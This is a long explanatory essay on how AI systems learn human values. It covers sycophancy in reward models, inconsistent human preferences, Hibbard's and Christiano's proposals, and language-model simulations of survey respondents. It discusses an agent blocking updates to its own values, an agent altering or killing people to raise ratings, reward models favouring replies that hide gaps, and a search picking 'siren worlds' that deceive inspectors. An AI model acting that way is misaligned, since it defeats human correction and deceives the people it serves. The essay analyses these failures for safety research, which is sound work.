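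More judges of the same kind won't remove the problem, because most of them will miss a well-hidden error. Better judging can make a large difference. For each of the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues had a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 replies, then picked the highest-scoring one. When a perfect judge of truth scored the replies, the chosen reply was still sycophantic for about 25% of the misconceptions, presumably because none of the 4,096 was truthful. When the Claude 2 reward model scored them, the figure was about 75%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Simply adding a request for truthfulness to the conversation before scoring improved the reward model's choices, but didn't bring them close to a perfect judge's.

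### Judging with part of the facts

Ruth asks her assistant to check her new tablets against the five she already takes, but it can find information on only four. One reply tells her this. Another says that the assistant has checked the tablets and found no problem. Ruth sees the replies but not the search, and the second reply looks better to her. She hasn't been careless, because an assistant that had checked all five might have written the same sentence.

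If many patients choose as she does, training rewards the assistant for leaving out the gap. Training can also reward a show of effort, because an assistant that lists a dozen pointless checks may look more diligent than one that quietly did the single check that mattered. The judges in both cases reason sensibly from what they see.

Developers can show the judges more information, such as a log of what the assistant did, but the extra material takes longer to read, and a patient may not understand it. Developers can also wait for the consequences, or simulate them, before asking for a judgment, as a later section explains.

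When someone describes a quarrel, the missing facts are usually those the other person would supply. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic model was less likely than the other model to mention that person or consider their point of view. The participants then rated the advice, but the people they had quarrelled with did not. Yang and colleagues describe a test of AI models that addresses this problem by presenting each dispute from both sides. It has 1,591 pairs of posts, each made up of a post by someone whom an online community had judged not to be at fault and a retelling from the other side. A model that finds neither narrator at fault is siding with whoever is speaking. Developers could show human judges both versions too, though it is not yet known how much their choices would change.

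### One reply or two

Whether people see replies singly or in pairs can also change which one they favour. Suppose one leaflet on chemotherapy lists four side effects in clean prose, and another lists eight but has two spelling mistakes. A patient who reads only one leaflet doesn't know whether it lists many side effects or few, but would notice spelling mistakes, so the clean leaflet may get the higher rating. A patient who reads both can see that the clean leaflet leaves out half the side effects, and may prefer the other. The psychologist Christopher Hsee explained that such reversals happen because some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison.

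Neither order is automatically right. Comparing replies makes it easier to see what one of them left out, which is a reason to judge them in pairs. But Ruth will get only one reply from her assistant, so a difference she would notice only by comparing replies may not affect her.

This matters for the evidence about flattery. Each participant in the quarrel experiment rated one model without seeing the other's reply, and people who press a thumbs-up button usually see only one reply. Flattery might be easier to spot beside a candid reply. The small gaps in the preference datasets, which do come from comparisons, fit that idea, but they involve different people and different questions. Testing it would require an experiment that shows people the same replies both singly and side by side.

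Unlike ratings, comparisons also remove errors that apply equally to both replies, though other errors remain. If Ruth adds two points to everything, her ratings are all too high, but her choices don't change because the extra points cancel. If she adds two points only for smooth prose, as in the first section, they don't cancel, and the smoother reply wins more often than it should.

People can also rank two options one way when they rate them and the opposite way when they choose between them, as the Las Vegas gamblers did when they priced bets and chose between them. A developer who pools ratings and choices may average two different rankings into one that nobody holds.

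Wording causes similar trouble. "Thirty in a hundred patients are alive after five years" and "seventy in a hundred have died" give Ruth the same information, yet she may strongly prefer one of them. Part of that preference is a legitimate one about how to hear bad news. It becomes an error if the reward model learns to reward the assistant for recommending whichever treatment can be described in terms of survival. A developer could detect the problem by describing every option both ways and looking for choices that flip, but this would not solve it, since the people Kahneman asked could not decide between their own conflicting answers.

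### The same question on another day

People also change their answers when the question stays the same, as the kidney studies in the first section showed. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, only 5 of the 52 people whose answers the researchers analysed were consistent on all six repeated pairs.

On divisive pairs, participants gave their usual answer roughly 86% of the time. If such a participant answers the same question on two independent occasions, the answers will match only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A developer who records one answer and tests it against the participant's answer on another day should therefore expect about 76% agreement on these questions. Even a perfect model of the participant's usual view can't be expected to do much better than 86%.

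The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed in about 80 to 83% of cases, depending on the type of model, only somewhat more than the 73 to 78% for models of two different people. Some disagreement is unavoidable with so little data, so the researchers repeated the exercise with simulated participants who always followed fixed rules. Models of these participants agreed about 89% of the time.

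The later study by Keswani and colleagues found that answers changed 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Participants were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. The number of differences seems to matter less. In the earlier study, participants gave the same answer 99% of the time for one pair that differed in all five features, because most of the features favoured the same patient.

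Both studies probably understate the problem. Of the 1,410 people who started the later study, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and people who return are likely to be more careful than those who don't. The sessions also spanned only a couple of weeks. For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead it predicted, so a specification someone wrote a year ago may be more out of date than these figures suggest.

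### Letting a program choose the questions

Every comparison takes somebody's time, so researchers often use active learning, in which a program chooses the most informative comparison to show next. The program fits a model to the answers so far and then picks one whose answer the model can't yet predict.

Suppose an AI is estimating how many extra months of life would make a second round of chemotherapy worthwhile to Ruth, and assumes the number is between 0 and 64. It first asks her about 32. If she says 32 is too few, it asks about 48, and after six questions it has narrowed the number to within a month. Asking about months chosen at random would usually take many more questions.

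But suppose Ruth's number is 40 when she answers the first question, so she says that 32 is too few. Thinking about the question then brings her number down to 20. The program now asks only about numbers above 32, and she accepts them all, so it concludes that her number is between 32 and 33. A few random questions would have revealed the change.

Practical active learning methods allow for some mistakes and can recover from them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested two such methods on simulated people whose preferences broke the usual assumptions. When preferences changed partway through and the cases had few features, the better method soon did better than random questions again. When the change was drastic and the cases had many features, both methods matched random questions or did worse. Active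 learning also lost its advantage when the program assumed the wrong kind of decision rule, such as a weighted sum for someone who decides by a short series of yes-or-no tests.

The questions whose answers a program can't predict are often the ones on which people waver. In simulations where people simply answered less consistently when two options were close, the better method of choosing questions still needed fewer of them than random selection. When the weights that people gave to the features varied from one question to the next, the method helped only if the variation was small. Mixing in some random questions and repeating a few old ones is a sensible precaution, since it lets the program detect when a person has changed her mind.

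### Time, experts and reasons

Asking the same question several times is the simplest remedy for inconsistent answers. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of five answers on separate days will match it about 98% of the time, provided they haven't changed their mind. An "undecided" button can also help, as it did in Flanigan and Si's simulations. Neither remedy corrects a preference for long or agreeable replies that people share.

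Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers about kidneys, so giving them more time might not help. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers that took at least nine seconds were 92.1% consistent, compared with 93.1% for all answers. On one divisive pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 when they kept to it. A message also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They apparently struggled with close calls, since they were least consistent when a model of their own priorities scored the two patients about equally. However, the study didn't assign anyone extra time, so it doesn't show whether thinking for much longer, such as an evening, would help. Extra time is more promising when there is a fact to find. For example, someone with an hour to test a program will catch errors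 that she would miss in ten minutes.

Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons along with their choices, because researchers can't tell from choices alone whether someone was tired or had changed their mind. If Ruth says she no longer wants the survival rate because her daughter is pregnant, a developer has grounds to update her recorded preference instead of averaging her old and new answers. But Wu's participants readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Ruth's stated reason is therefore a hypothesis about why she chose as she did, and the developer can test it by asking her about a case where that reason doesn't apply.

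Expert judges help with errors of fact. The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o are some evidence that experience also helps people notice flattery. But this was one episode, and other testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. Expertise helps less with questions of value. An oncologist comparing two replies can see that one gives the wrong survival rate, but she has no special knowledge of whether Ruth wants to know the correct rate.

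## How would a simulated person's judgments of many histories guide an AI?

Ruth knows better than any oncologist whether she wants to hear the survival rate, but she would tire long before judging everything that might follow from each reply. Hibbard proposes that an AI learn a model that predicts her judgments and use it instead of asking her. The AI would model everyone else too, because he is considering one powerful enough to affect a whole society.

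### An agent that only watches

Hibbard's proposal starts from the problem that an AI has to be powerful to learn what people value, but a powerful AI is dangerous until it has learned this. He therefore divides the work between two programs, which he calls agents. The first observes people for as long as its designers choose, and its only action is to report a model of the world, including the people in it.

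The model is itself a program, one that could have produced what the agent observed. Among all candidate programs *q*, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

P(observations | *q*) × prior(*q*)

The prior is how plausible the program was before the observations, and it halves with each extra bit of length. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives the example of a program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. It would generate the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin would generate them with probability 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, it is the more probable of the two, even though it fits slightly worse. The longer program becomes more probable only after about 90 observations in the same proportions.

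A detailed model of Ruth would be a much longer program than a model of a typical patient. So until the agent had watched her for a long time, the best-scoring model might treat her as typical, when she needs one that reflects how she differs from other patients.

The agent also has to learn what happens when an AI acts, without acting itself. Hibbard proposes giving each person a separate companion program that talks only to that person, and having the first agent watch these conversations. He argues that no companion would see enough people to build a model of society, so none could manipulate society. Today's assistants don't meet this condition, because their language models have learned from the writing of a great many people.

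He also proves that the first agent can't gain from a false report, because its score depends only on how well the model explains past observations, which the report can't change. The proof doesn't cover what people do with the model afterwards, and he admits that the observation alone is very intrusive. He suggests a contract in which people agree to be modelled and in return have their values represented, so anyone who refused would presumably have no say.

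### A rating for each moment

The second agent acts using the model. Before each action, it works out what might follow and asks the modelled people to rate the possibilities from 0 to 1. The question and answer are in ordinary language, so the designers only need the program to answer as Ruth would, without having to find her values inside it. For young children, the agent can ask their modelled parents.

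The model includes chance, so the simulated Ruth may answer the same question differently on different runs. The agent averages her possible answers, weighted by their probability, and leaves out runs in which she doesn't answer in time. Suppose she would say 0.7 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 with probability 0.3, and would otherwise give no answer. Her rating is

(0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.6

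In the simplest version, the agent then averages the ratings of everyone on a list that its designers have drawn up.

The calculation adds up the ratings for each step of an imagined future, multiplying by a further factor γ at each step so that later ratings count for less. This example uses only Ruth's ratings over three months. If the assistant opens with the survival rate, she has a bad first month and two good ones, which she rates 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. If it avoids the subject, her ratings are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the honest reply scores higher, at about 1.77 compared with 1.56. With γ at 0.3, it scores lower, at about 0.71 compared with 0.90. Hibbard recommends setting γ close to 1 so that long-term consequences count.

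One advantage he claims over written values is that the agent can ask about histories that nobody would think of while writing. Ruth's two instructions didn't cover a talking likeness of her, but the agent could ask the model of her daughter to rate several versions of a life with one. Another advantage is that the people being asked don't have to predict anything, as voters do when they guess what a policy will lead to. The simulated Ruth only has to judge results that the agent has already predicted, so she needn't know whether a second round of chemotherapy would keep her from the wedding in June.

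To show that such a model is possible, he points out that long-married couples can often finish each other's sentences. But they do this in situations they have shared many times. The agent would mostly need to know what Ruth would say about situations no one has been in.

### Raising the ratings by changing the people

The agent could also raise the ratings by changing people, since they are part of the world it can affect. Hibbard's own 2001 proposal had this problem. He suggested training an AI to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and to treat it as a reward. Such an AI might alter people so that they looked happy all the time. A drawing in his book shows an AI that is rewarded for helping a man, then operates on the man's brain so that the rewards no longer depend on its help.

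The first version of his formula has the same weakness, because the agent asks each person for a rating as that person would be in the imagined future. An operation that left Ruth delighted with everything would earn a perfect score. He therefore changes who gives the rating. The agent runs two copies of the model, one set in the future and the other in the present. It turns the future copy into an interactive display with pictures and sound, and the present-day Ruth in the other copy explores it and gives a number. With invented ratings, the change works like this:

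| Imagined spring | Rated by Ruth as she would be then | Rated by Ruth as she is now |
|---|---|---|
| At home with her daughter | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| After an operation that makes everything delight her | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A man holding a syringe can reason in the same way. He may foresee that as an addict he would neglect his health, family and work. He cares about them now, so he puts the syringe down.

The original utility function, u(*h*ₘ, *h*′), takes the history from which the agent learned its model and the future history it is judging. The new version, u(*h*ₘ, *h*ₓ, *h*′), adds a third argument, *h*ₓ, for the point in time from which the agent takes people's values. The flawed version took those values from the future. The repair takes them from the present by setting *h*ₓ = *h*ₘ, so a later change to Ruth's brain can't raise the rating.

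Only the ratings of people who exist now count, so the agent can't gain by creating people who are easy to please. People who die are still counted, with a rating of 0, because otherwise the agent could gain by killing dissatisfied people. For example, if three people's ratings are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, dropping the third person after their death would raise the average from 0.63 to 0.9, while counting them as 0 lowers it to 0.6.

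### Adding up ratings from people who disagree

The same three ratings cause problems even when nobody dies. Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two treatments. The first leaves two patients at 0.9 and a third at 0.1, and the second leaves all three at 0.6. The plain average is higher for the first, at 0.63 compared with 0.60.

Hibbard cites the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that economic inequalities should most benefit the people who are worst off. If the agent considered only the lowest rating, it would choose the second treatment. But if one patient rated every future at 0.1, the agent could then have no reason to help anyone else.

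His compromise is to pass each rating through a function that always increases, but more slowly at higher ratings, and then average the results. One such function is f(*x*) = *x*(3 − *x*)/2, which turns 0.9 into 0.945, 0.1 into 0.145 and 0.6 into 0.72. The second treatment now has the higher average, 0.72 to 0.68. Raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the sum, about twice as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

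The choice of function can decide the result. The flatter curve f(*x*) = *x*(9 − *x*)/8 also meets his conditions, but it ranks the first treatment higher again, by 0.64 to 0.63. He leaves the choice open, so before the agent asks anyone anything, the designers would have to make a value judgment about how much extra weight the worst off should get.

Ratings do have one advantage over choices, in that they can record how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, 60% of patients slightly prefer to hear the survival rate at once and 40% dread it. Suppose the majority rate an immediate answer at 0.70 and a question first at 0.65, while the minority rate them at 0.30 and 0.55. Asking first has the higher average rating, 0.61 to 0.54, though it would lose a vote.

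This works only if 0.30 means the same thing to everyone. Hibbard concedes there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's ratings. He defends the limits of 0 and 1 as a kind of "one person, one vote", since nobody can contribute more than 1. But Miriam may be reserved, with ratings that run from 0.4 to 0.6, while her neighbour's run from 0 to 1. The neighbour then has five times her influence even if they care equally.

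The agent could rescale each person's ratings so that their worst history gets 0 and their best gets 1. That would be fairer to Miriam, and since the histories include catastrophes, everyone's 0 would be something terrible. But it would still treat two people's worst histories as equally bad when one of them might suffer far more. Hibbard replies that without some way of combining people's values, the agent could serve only one person, who would become a dictator. This is a good reason to adopt some rule for combining ratings, but not a reason to choose his rule over others.

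### A long reflection in place of a snapshot

A rating records what Ruth thinks after a short look at a future, and she might think differently after a year. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) replaces this short look with a very long process of thought. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure for working out what is good instead of a description of it.

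*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, describes a method in which designers make a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an environment in which it can spend centuries reflecting. The AI should then follow whatever utility function the brain arrives at. Nobody has to run the simulation. The post compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is exact but complicated to compute. An AI could act on its best estimate of the utility function, and without simulating a single day, it might be nearly certain that the reflecting brain would condemn torture.

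Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously end in disaster. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

Reflection might correct a prejudice or a mistake that a snapshot would record. It might also make the brain very different from the person it started as. If Ruth's model concluded after three centuries that grief is an illusion, she could reasonably say that this was no longer her view. Because nobody has thought for three centuries, no experiment could check the AI's estimate of the result.

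*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every simplification in the brain model becomes an ethical assumption. For example, one reason to leave out hunger is that the paper's author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, but the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, also seems important to empathy. Designers would have to settle many such questions, as well as how long the brain should reflect, and each answer could change the resulting utility function.

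*On the limits of idealized values* raises a related doubt about using any idealised process as the standard of what someone values. It lists indeterminacy and circularity among the problems, and concludes that people can choose how much authority to give the results. On that view, Ruth could take advice from a wiser version of herself without being bound by it.

The reflecting mind could also judge actions instead of futures. *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano's blog post on Arbital, defines the value of an action as how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. He might have to become a very different person to judge whole worlds well, because they are so vast, while actions are "close to home". Ruth's model would then consider whether the assistant should open with the survival rate, without having to rate every future that might follow.

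This gives up one advantage Hibbard claims, because whoever judges an action has to foresee its consequences. The post replies that the reflecting mind only has to be as wise as the AI. If the AI can't anticipate that people would like an action because of some remote consequence, that consequence can't guide the AI anyway.

### Errors in the model

Hibbard notes that an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. An agent that consults a model of Ruth can similarly mispredict what will happen, and it can also mispredict what she would think of it. Either error changes the ratings, so the agent pursues the wrong outcome.

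If the simulated Ruth rates every cheerful future too high, running the simulation more times won't remove that systematic error. Averaging over many people cancels errors that differ from person to person, as Hibbard says, but it leaves errors that the models share.

His main reply is that the model can improve, because the agent relearns it as more observations come in. He expects that with enough interaction and computing power, the model could approximate human values as closely as anyone likes. That may be true for situations people actually get into, but the observations come from ordinary life, and the agent's choices may depend on ratings of futures unlike anything it has seen. The next section describes experiments on whether current models can stand in for people even in familiar situations.

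Even a perfect model of Ruth would predict only what she would say. If the wording of a survival rate sways her, an accurate simulation's answers will change with the wording too. The display could reduce this problem by showing events instead of describing them, but somebody would still have to choose what it shows first.

### Histories that only look good

Suppose an AI designs possible futures and people inspect them before choosing one. If the AI is malicious, it could design a future that charms every inspector but hides terrible suffering where none of them looks. Writers on AI safety call such a future a siren world.

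Even without a malicious designer, some of the many possible futures will happen to pass every inspection while being terrible, and a search for the highest rating will tend to find them. Many more will be mediocre but superbly presented, with people who keep telling one another how happy they are. People in a good future have other things to do, so it may score lower than a future that only looks good. The reward models in the experiments by Gao and colleagues failed in a milder way when a search optimized too hard for their scores.

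The more futures an agent searches, the more likely it is to choose a siren world. Suppose one future in a billion is a siren world. A search through a thousand random futures has about a one in a million chance of including one. A search through a trillion will include about a thousand, and if they score 0.99 while the best of the other futures score 0.95, the agent will choose a siren world.

Hibbard's repair does not rule this out. The second agent builds the display that the simulated people explore, and the display covers only a short period at the end of each history. Ruth's model might see a contented family and miss the months of manipulation that made them contented. If the agent rates every month, it will show the model those months too, but skilful manipulation may look like friendly conversation.

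He replies that the simulated people choose what to look at in the display, so they can check for anything hidden. The agent also averages many people's ratings, and he thinks it reasonable to expect that people as a whole will rate catastrophes low when they see them. This should stop most crude deceptions, but it is less reassuring against a search that rewards exactly those futures in which people look in the wrong places.

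One defence is to search fewer futures, for example only those that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million. If one future in a billion is a siren world, the chance that this set contains one is only about 3%. The calculation fails if one of the decisions is to switch on another AI that maximises ratings, because the futures that AI would produce are far from random. A narrow search can also miss very good futures.

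Another defence is to accept the first future that people rate as good enough. This removes the pressure to find the most seductive future, but the accepted one could still be bad in ways that the raters didn't think to check.

The reflecting brain in Christiano's proposal might be harder to manipulate, as long as the AI can't send it anything while it thinks. But the brain would still give the AI a utility function, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that a function close to the right one can have a very different maximum.

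### Values that change

Using people's present values stops the agent from gaining by altering people, but it would also make the agent serve those values forever, even after they became outdated. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He thinks badly outdated values are a bigger risk than a changing utility function, so he has the agent relearn people's values at regular intervals.

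The agent may have a reason to prevent this update. Suppose people today rate a plan at 0.8, and the agent predicts that their values will shift. After updating to the new values, it would follow another plan, which people today rate at 0.5. By today's ratings, the agent does better if it blocks the update. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies agents that learn their values and may try to influence what they learn. He describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

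Hibbard makes the updates part of the agent's definition, so the agent doesn't choose whether to make them. He acknowledges that this may not be enough, because the agent might conclude that it should remove the updates from its definition. The two stages help a little, because a long period of observation makes the first set of values more accurate, so they need less correction. Later in the book, he proposes a more general solution, which is an agent that models itself.

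An agent could also shape people's values without changing its own definition. If most people today rated futures poorly when their grandchildren disagreed with them, the agent would have a reason to keep the grandchildren from disagreeing. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* raises a similar worry, that people caught up in status games may want to protect their moral views from further change and reflection.

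Asking future people instead would bring back the original flaw, since the agent's actions help shape who they are. They would also have a stake in the answer. A child who exists only because of some disaster might be reluctant to say the disaster should never have happened. Present people don't have this stake, but they lack whatever future people have learned. Perhaps the display could let today's Ruth question her later self and hear her reasons before giving a rating, although that would give a persuasive agent another opportunity to influence her.

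The list of people has to change too. Hibbard suggests that its current members decide by consensus whom to add. He admits that trusting everyone's collective judgment has risks, and gives the example of slavery, which persisted for most of a century after the American constitution established a democracy. A list drawn up by the voters of 1800 would have left out enslaved people, who most needed to be on it.

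### Seeing a life and living it

Ruth can watch a simulated year of treatment in an afternoon without ever feeling sick. Hibbard accepts that seeing a future is less accurate than experiencing it, and relies on people to recognise a catastrophe when they see one. They probably would, but most of the agent's choices would be between futures that are not catastrophes, and people can badly mispredict how they would feel in those.

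The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked academics waiting for a tenure decision how happy they would be in the years after being denied it. These academics predicted much less happiness than others who had been denied tenure in recent years reported. The study compared different people, so it doesn't show how wrong any one forecast was. The usual explanation is that people imagine the bad event and overlook how they will adapt to it.

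If Ruth does the same, she and a faithful model of her will both rate a future with a permanent disability too low, and so will the models of most other people. The agent might then take large risks to spare people conditions they would have found bearable.

Asking the later Ruth would avoid this error, because she would have adapted. But adaptation looks a lot like the operation that makes everything delight her, since both leave her content with something she would have rejected beforehand. Most people would accept adaptation but refuse the operation, and Hibbard's formula treats them differently only if the present-day Ruth does.

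People also misjudge episodes they have lived through. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra.

Kahneman's explanation was that people's memory of an episode depends mainly on its worst moment and its end, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. Suppose each ten seconds has a discomfort of 8 in the coldest water and 6 in the warmer water. Total discomfort is then 48 for the short trial and 66 for the long one. But the average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so people remember the long one as milder.

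A system that showed Ruth's model a whole history and asked for one rating could make this mistake on a large scale. It might favour a treatment that lasted months longer than another because its last weeks were easy. Hibbard's agent is less prone to this mistake because it collects a rating for each moment and adds them up, so three bad months count for more than two.

But adding up moments loses whatever depends on their order. With γ close to 1, a year in which Ruth quarrels with her daughter and then makes peace gets nearly the same total as a year in which they start at peace and end in a quarrel. Ruth would surely not call them equal. Choosing extra pain for the sake of a milder ending looks like a mistake, but Ruth's wish to end on good terms with her daughter looks like one of her values. Before they could ask Ruth's model anything, the designers would have to choose between rating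 whole histories, which would include both the mistake and the value, and adding up moments, which would leave out both.

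## How well can today's AI models stand in for human evaluators?

Researchers have built models of a few thousand real people, but nobody has built one as accurate as the model of Ruth that Hibbard's agent would consult. Researchers give a language model what a person has said about herself, ask it to answer new questions as she would, and compare its answers with hers. Developers also use models instead of people to judge replies, usually without having them imitate a particular person.

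### Simulations of a thousand people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and opinions. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

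The researchers built their first simulations with GPT-4o and have since rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. The table shows how often different predictions matched a participant's answers to 150 survey questions. The researchers never gave a simulation the participant's answer to the question it was predicting.

| Basis of the prediction | Matches |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
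| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Participants matched their own answers only 79.5% of the time after two weeks, so that is a fairer target for a simulation than 100%, and researchers often divide accuracy by it. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on similar simulations, reports that the original GPT-4o versions score 83 to 86% on this relative measure. The best new simulations reach about 92% (72.8 / 79.5). But giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75% on the same measure, so the best simulations close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

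The interviews contained the answer to only about one question in ten, and information from which it could be inferred for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so modeling Ruth might not require a two-hour interview.

The simulations did much worse in the games, where participants decided how much money to share with other people or entrust to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations were off by 0.29 on average, no better than guessing the average choice every time (0.28). The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. A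 model of Ruth could likewise learn from her letters that she values candour and still mispredict whether she would open the envelope with her scan results.

### Right about the average and wrong about the person

Another group of researchers built simulations of 2,058 Americans, which they call digital twins, from the people's answers to about 500 questions. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, the twins were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which people were consistent with their own answers.

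In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The researchers compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, with the gap expressed as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth of the range, so accuracy is 0.83.

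| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers, and at 0.20 it is weak.

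A model's answers can be close to people's without reflecting how those people differ. Suppose half of all patients rate their wish to hear the survival rate at 3 out of 7, and the other half rate it at 5. A model that answers 4 for everyone gets the average exactly right and is only one point off for each patient, but an assistant couldn't use it to tell which patients want the number. A second model that answers 4 for the first half and 6 for the second is also one point off every time, and its average is too high, but it separates the two groups perfectly. Results like the first model's occur in real surveys. On one question about the police, the GPT-4o simulations matched 94% of participants in the interview study, presumably because nearly everyone gave the same answer, but the correlation was −0.01.

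The twins weren't especially good at predicting average answers either. Their average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a survey with ten respondents.

Models built to predict groups can do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how answers are distributed within a group. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers to match its predictions. Simply using the national figure would have given 5.6%, so the national figure accounts for most of the accuracy. But the system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model.

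*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of group simulation, found that models were worst at simulating religious and ideological groups. Models that scored higher on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning also simulated groups better (a correlation of 0.94), which suggests that newer models will improve. Predicting how a group will react to a change is harder. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) ran models through a well-known survey experiment on how accurate people think claims are. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the effect sizes varied between models and often didn't match those in humans.

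### Errors that have shrunk and errors that have not

Simulated people differ too little from one another. In the twin studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin's answers differed by an average of 0.252 of the scale from those of the person it simulated, but by only 0.175 from those of a model that knew nothing about that person. A developer who consulted such twins about bad news would find mostly mild opinions and underestimate how many patients dread the number and how many insist on it.

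The twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closest to those of models that knew only the person's demographics, even though the twins had hundreds of other answers to draw on. Park and colleagues repeated these tests with Opus 5.5. When they gave it only demographics, it agreed with the generic model 75% of the time and with the person 61%. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64%. It also agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic stereotype.

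Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1 and got no better results overall. The questions may matter more than the model. Park's simulations predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey, or from an interview on similar subjects. Peng's twins had to predict answers in new studies on subjects that the old questions had barely covered. A model of Ruth would presumably also do best on questions similar to those she has already answered.

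Newer models match people's survey answers more often. Opus 5.5 improved on GPT-4o by about 4 percentage points. In a comparison on 50 participants, GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, improved on GPT-4o by 5 points. Some of Opus 5.5's gain comes from consistency, since it gives the same answer when asked again far more often than people do. When the researchers corrected for inconsistency in both the people and the simulations, Opus 5.5 and GPT-4o had indistinguishable correlations with people's survey answers.

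Two errors were larger with Opus 5.5 than with GPT-4o. The spread of answers in the interview simulations was 84% of the human spread, down from 93%, and the simulations exaggerated the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 5.2, up from 3.3.

Some of these errors concern morality. In one of the experiments, which tested how fairness affects people's emotions, the effect was more than three times as large among the GPT-4o interview simulations as among people. Peng's twins expressed more trust in other people, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, than their human counterparts did. They also matched people less well on questions that had a socially desirable answer. If this carries over to patients, simulated patients would overstate how much real patients want candour, because wanting the truth sounds admirable.

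The twins were also too rational and too well informed. They answered factual questions perfectly when people did not. People tend to keep the option a form has preselected, and the twins did so strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one, probably because they had learned the classic result from their training text. Tests based on famous experiments can therefore make simulations look more human than they are. In Park's money games, neither richer information nor additional training made the simulated choices less rational in a way that matched people's.

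The effect of wording is less clear. The way researchers described the person mattered little, since a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well. But the twins matched people less closely when participants saw different versions of a question. A model may draw conclusions from a detail that the researchers varied at random. For example, if a therapy costs £20 in one version of a question and £200 in another, the model may infer that the £200 therapy is for more serious cases. Ruth's model might make a similar inference from the way an assistant phrases a survival rate.

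### AI judges in place of human ones

An AI judge's task is usually to pick the better reply, while a digital twin's is to predict which one Ruth would choose. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training on AI judges' choices worked about as well as training on people's. This doesn't show that AI judges agree with people on individual cases, because two sets of judges can make different mistakes and still produce equally good models.

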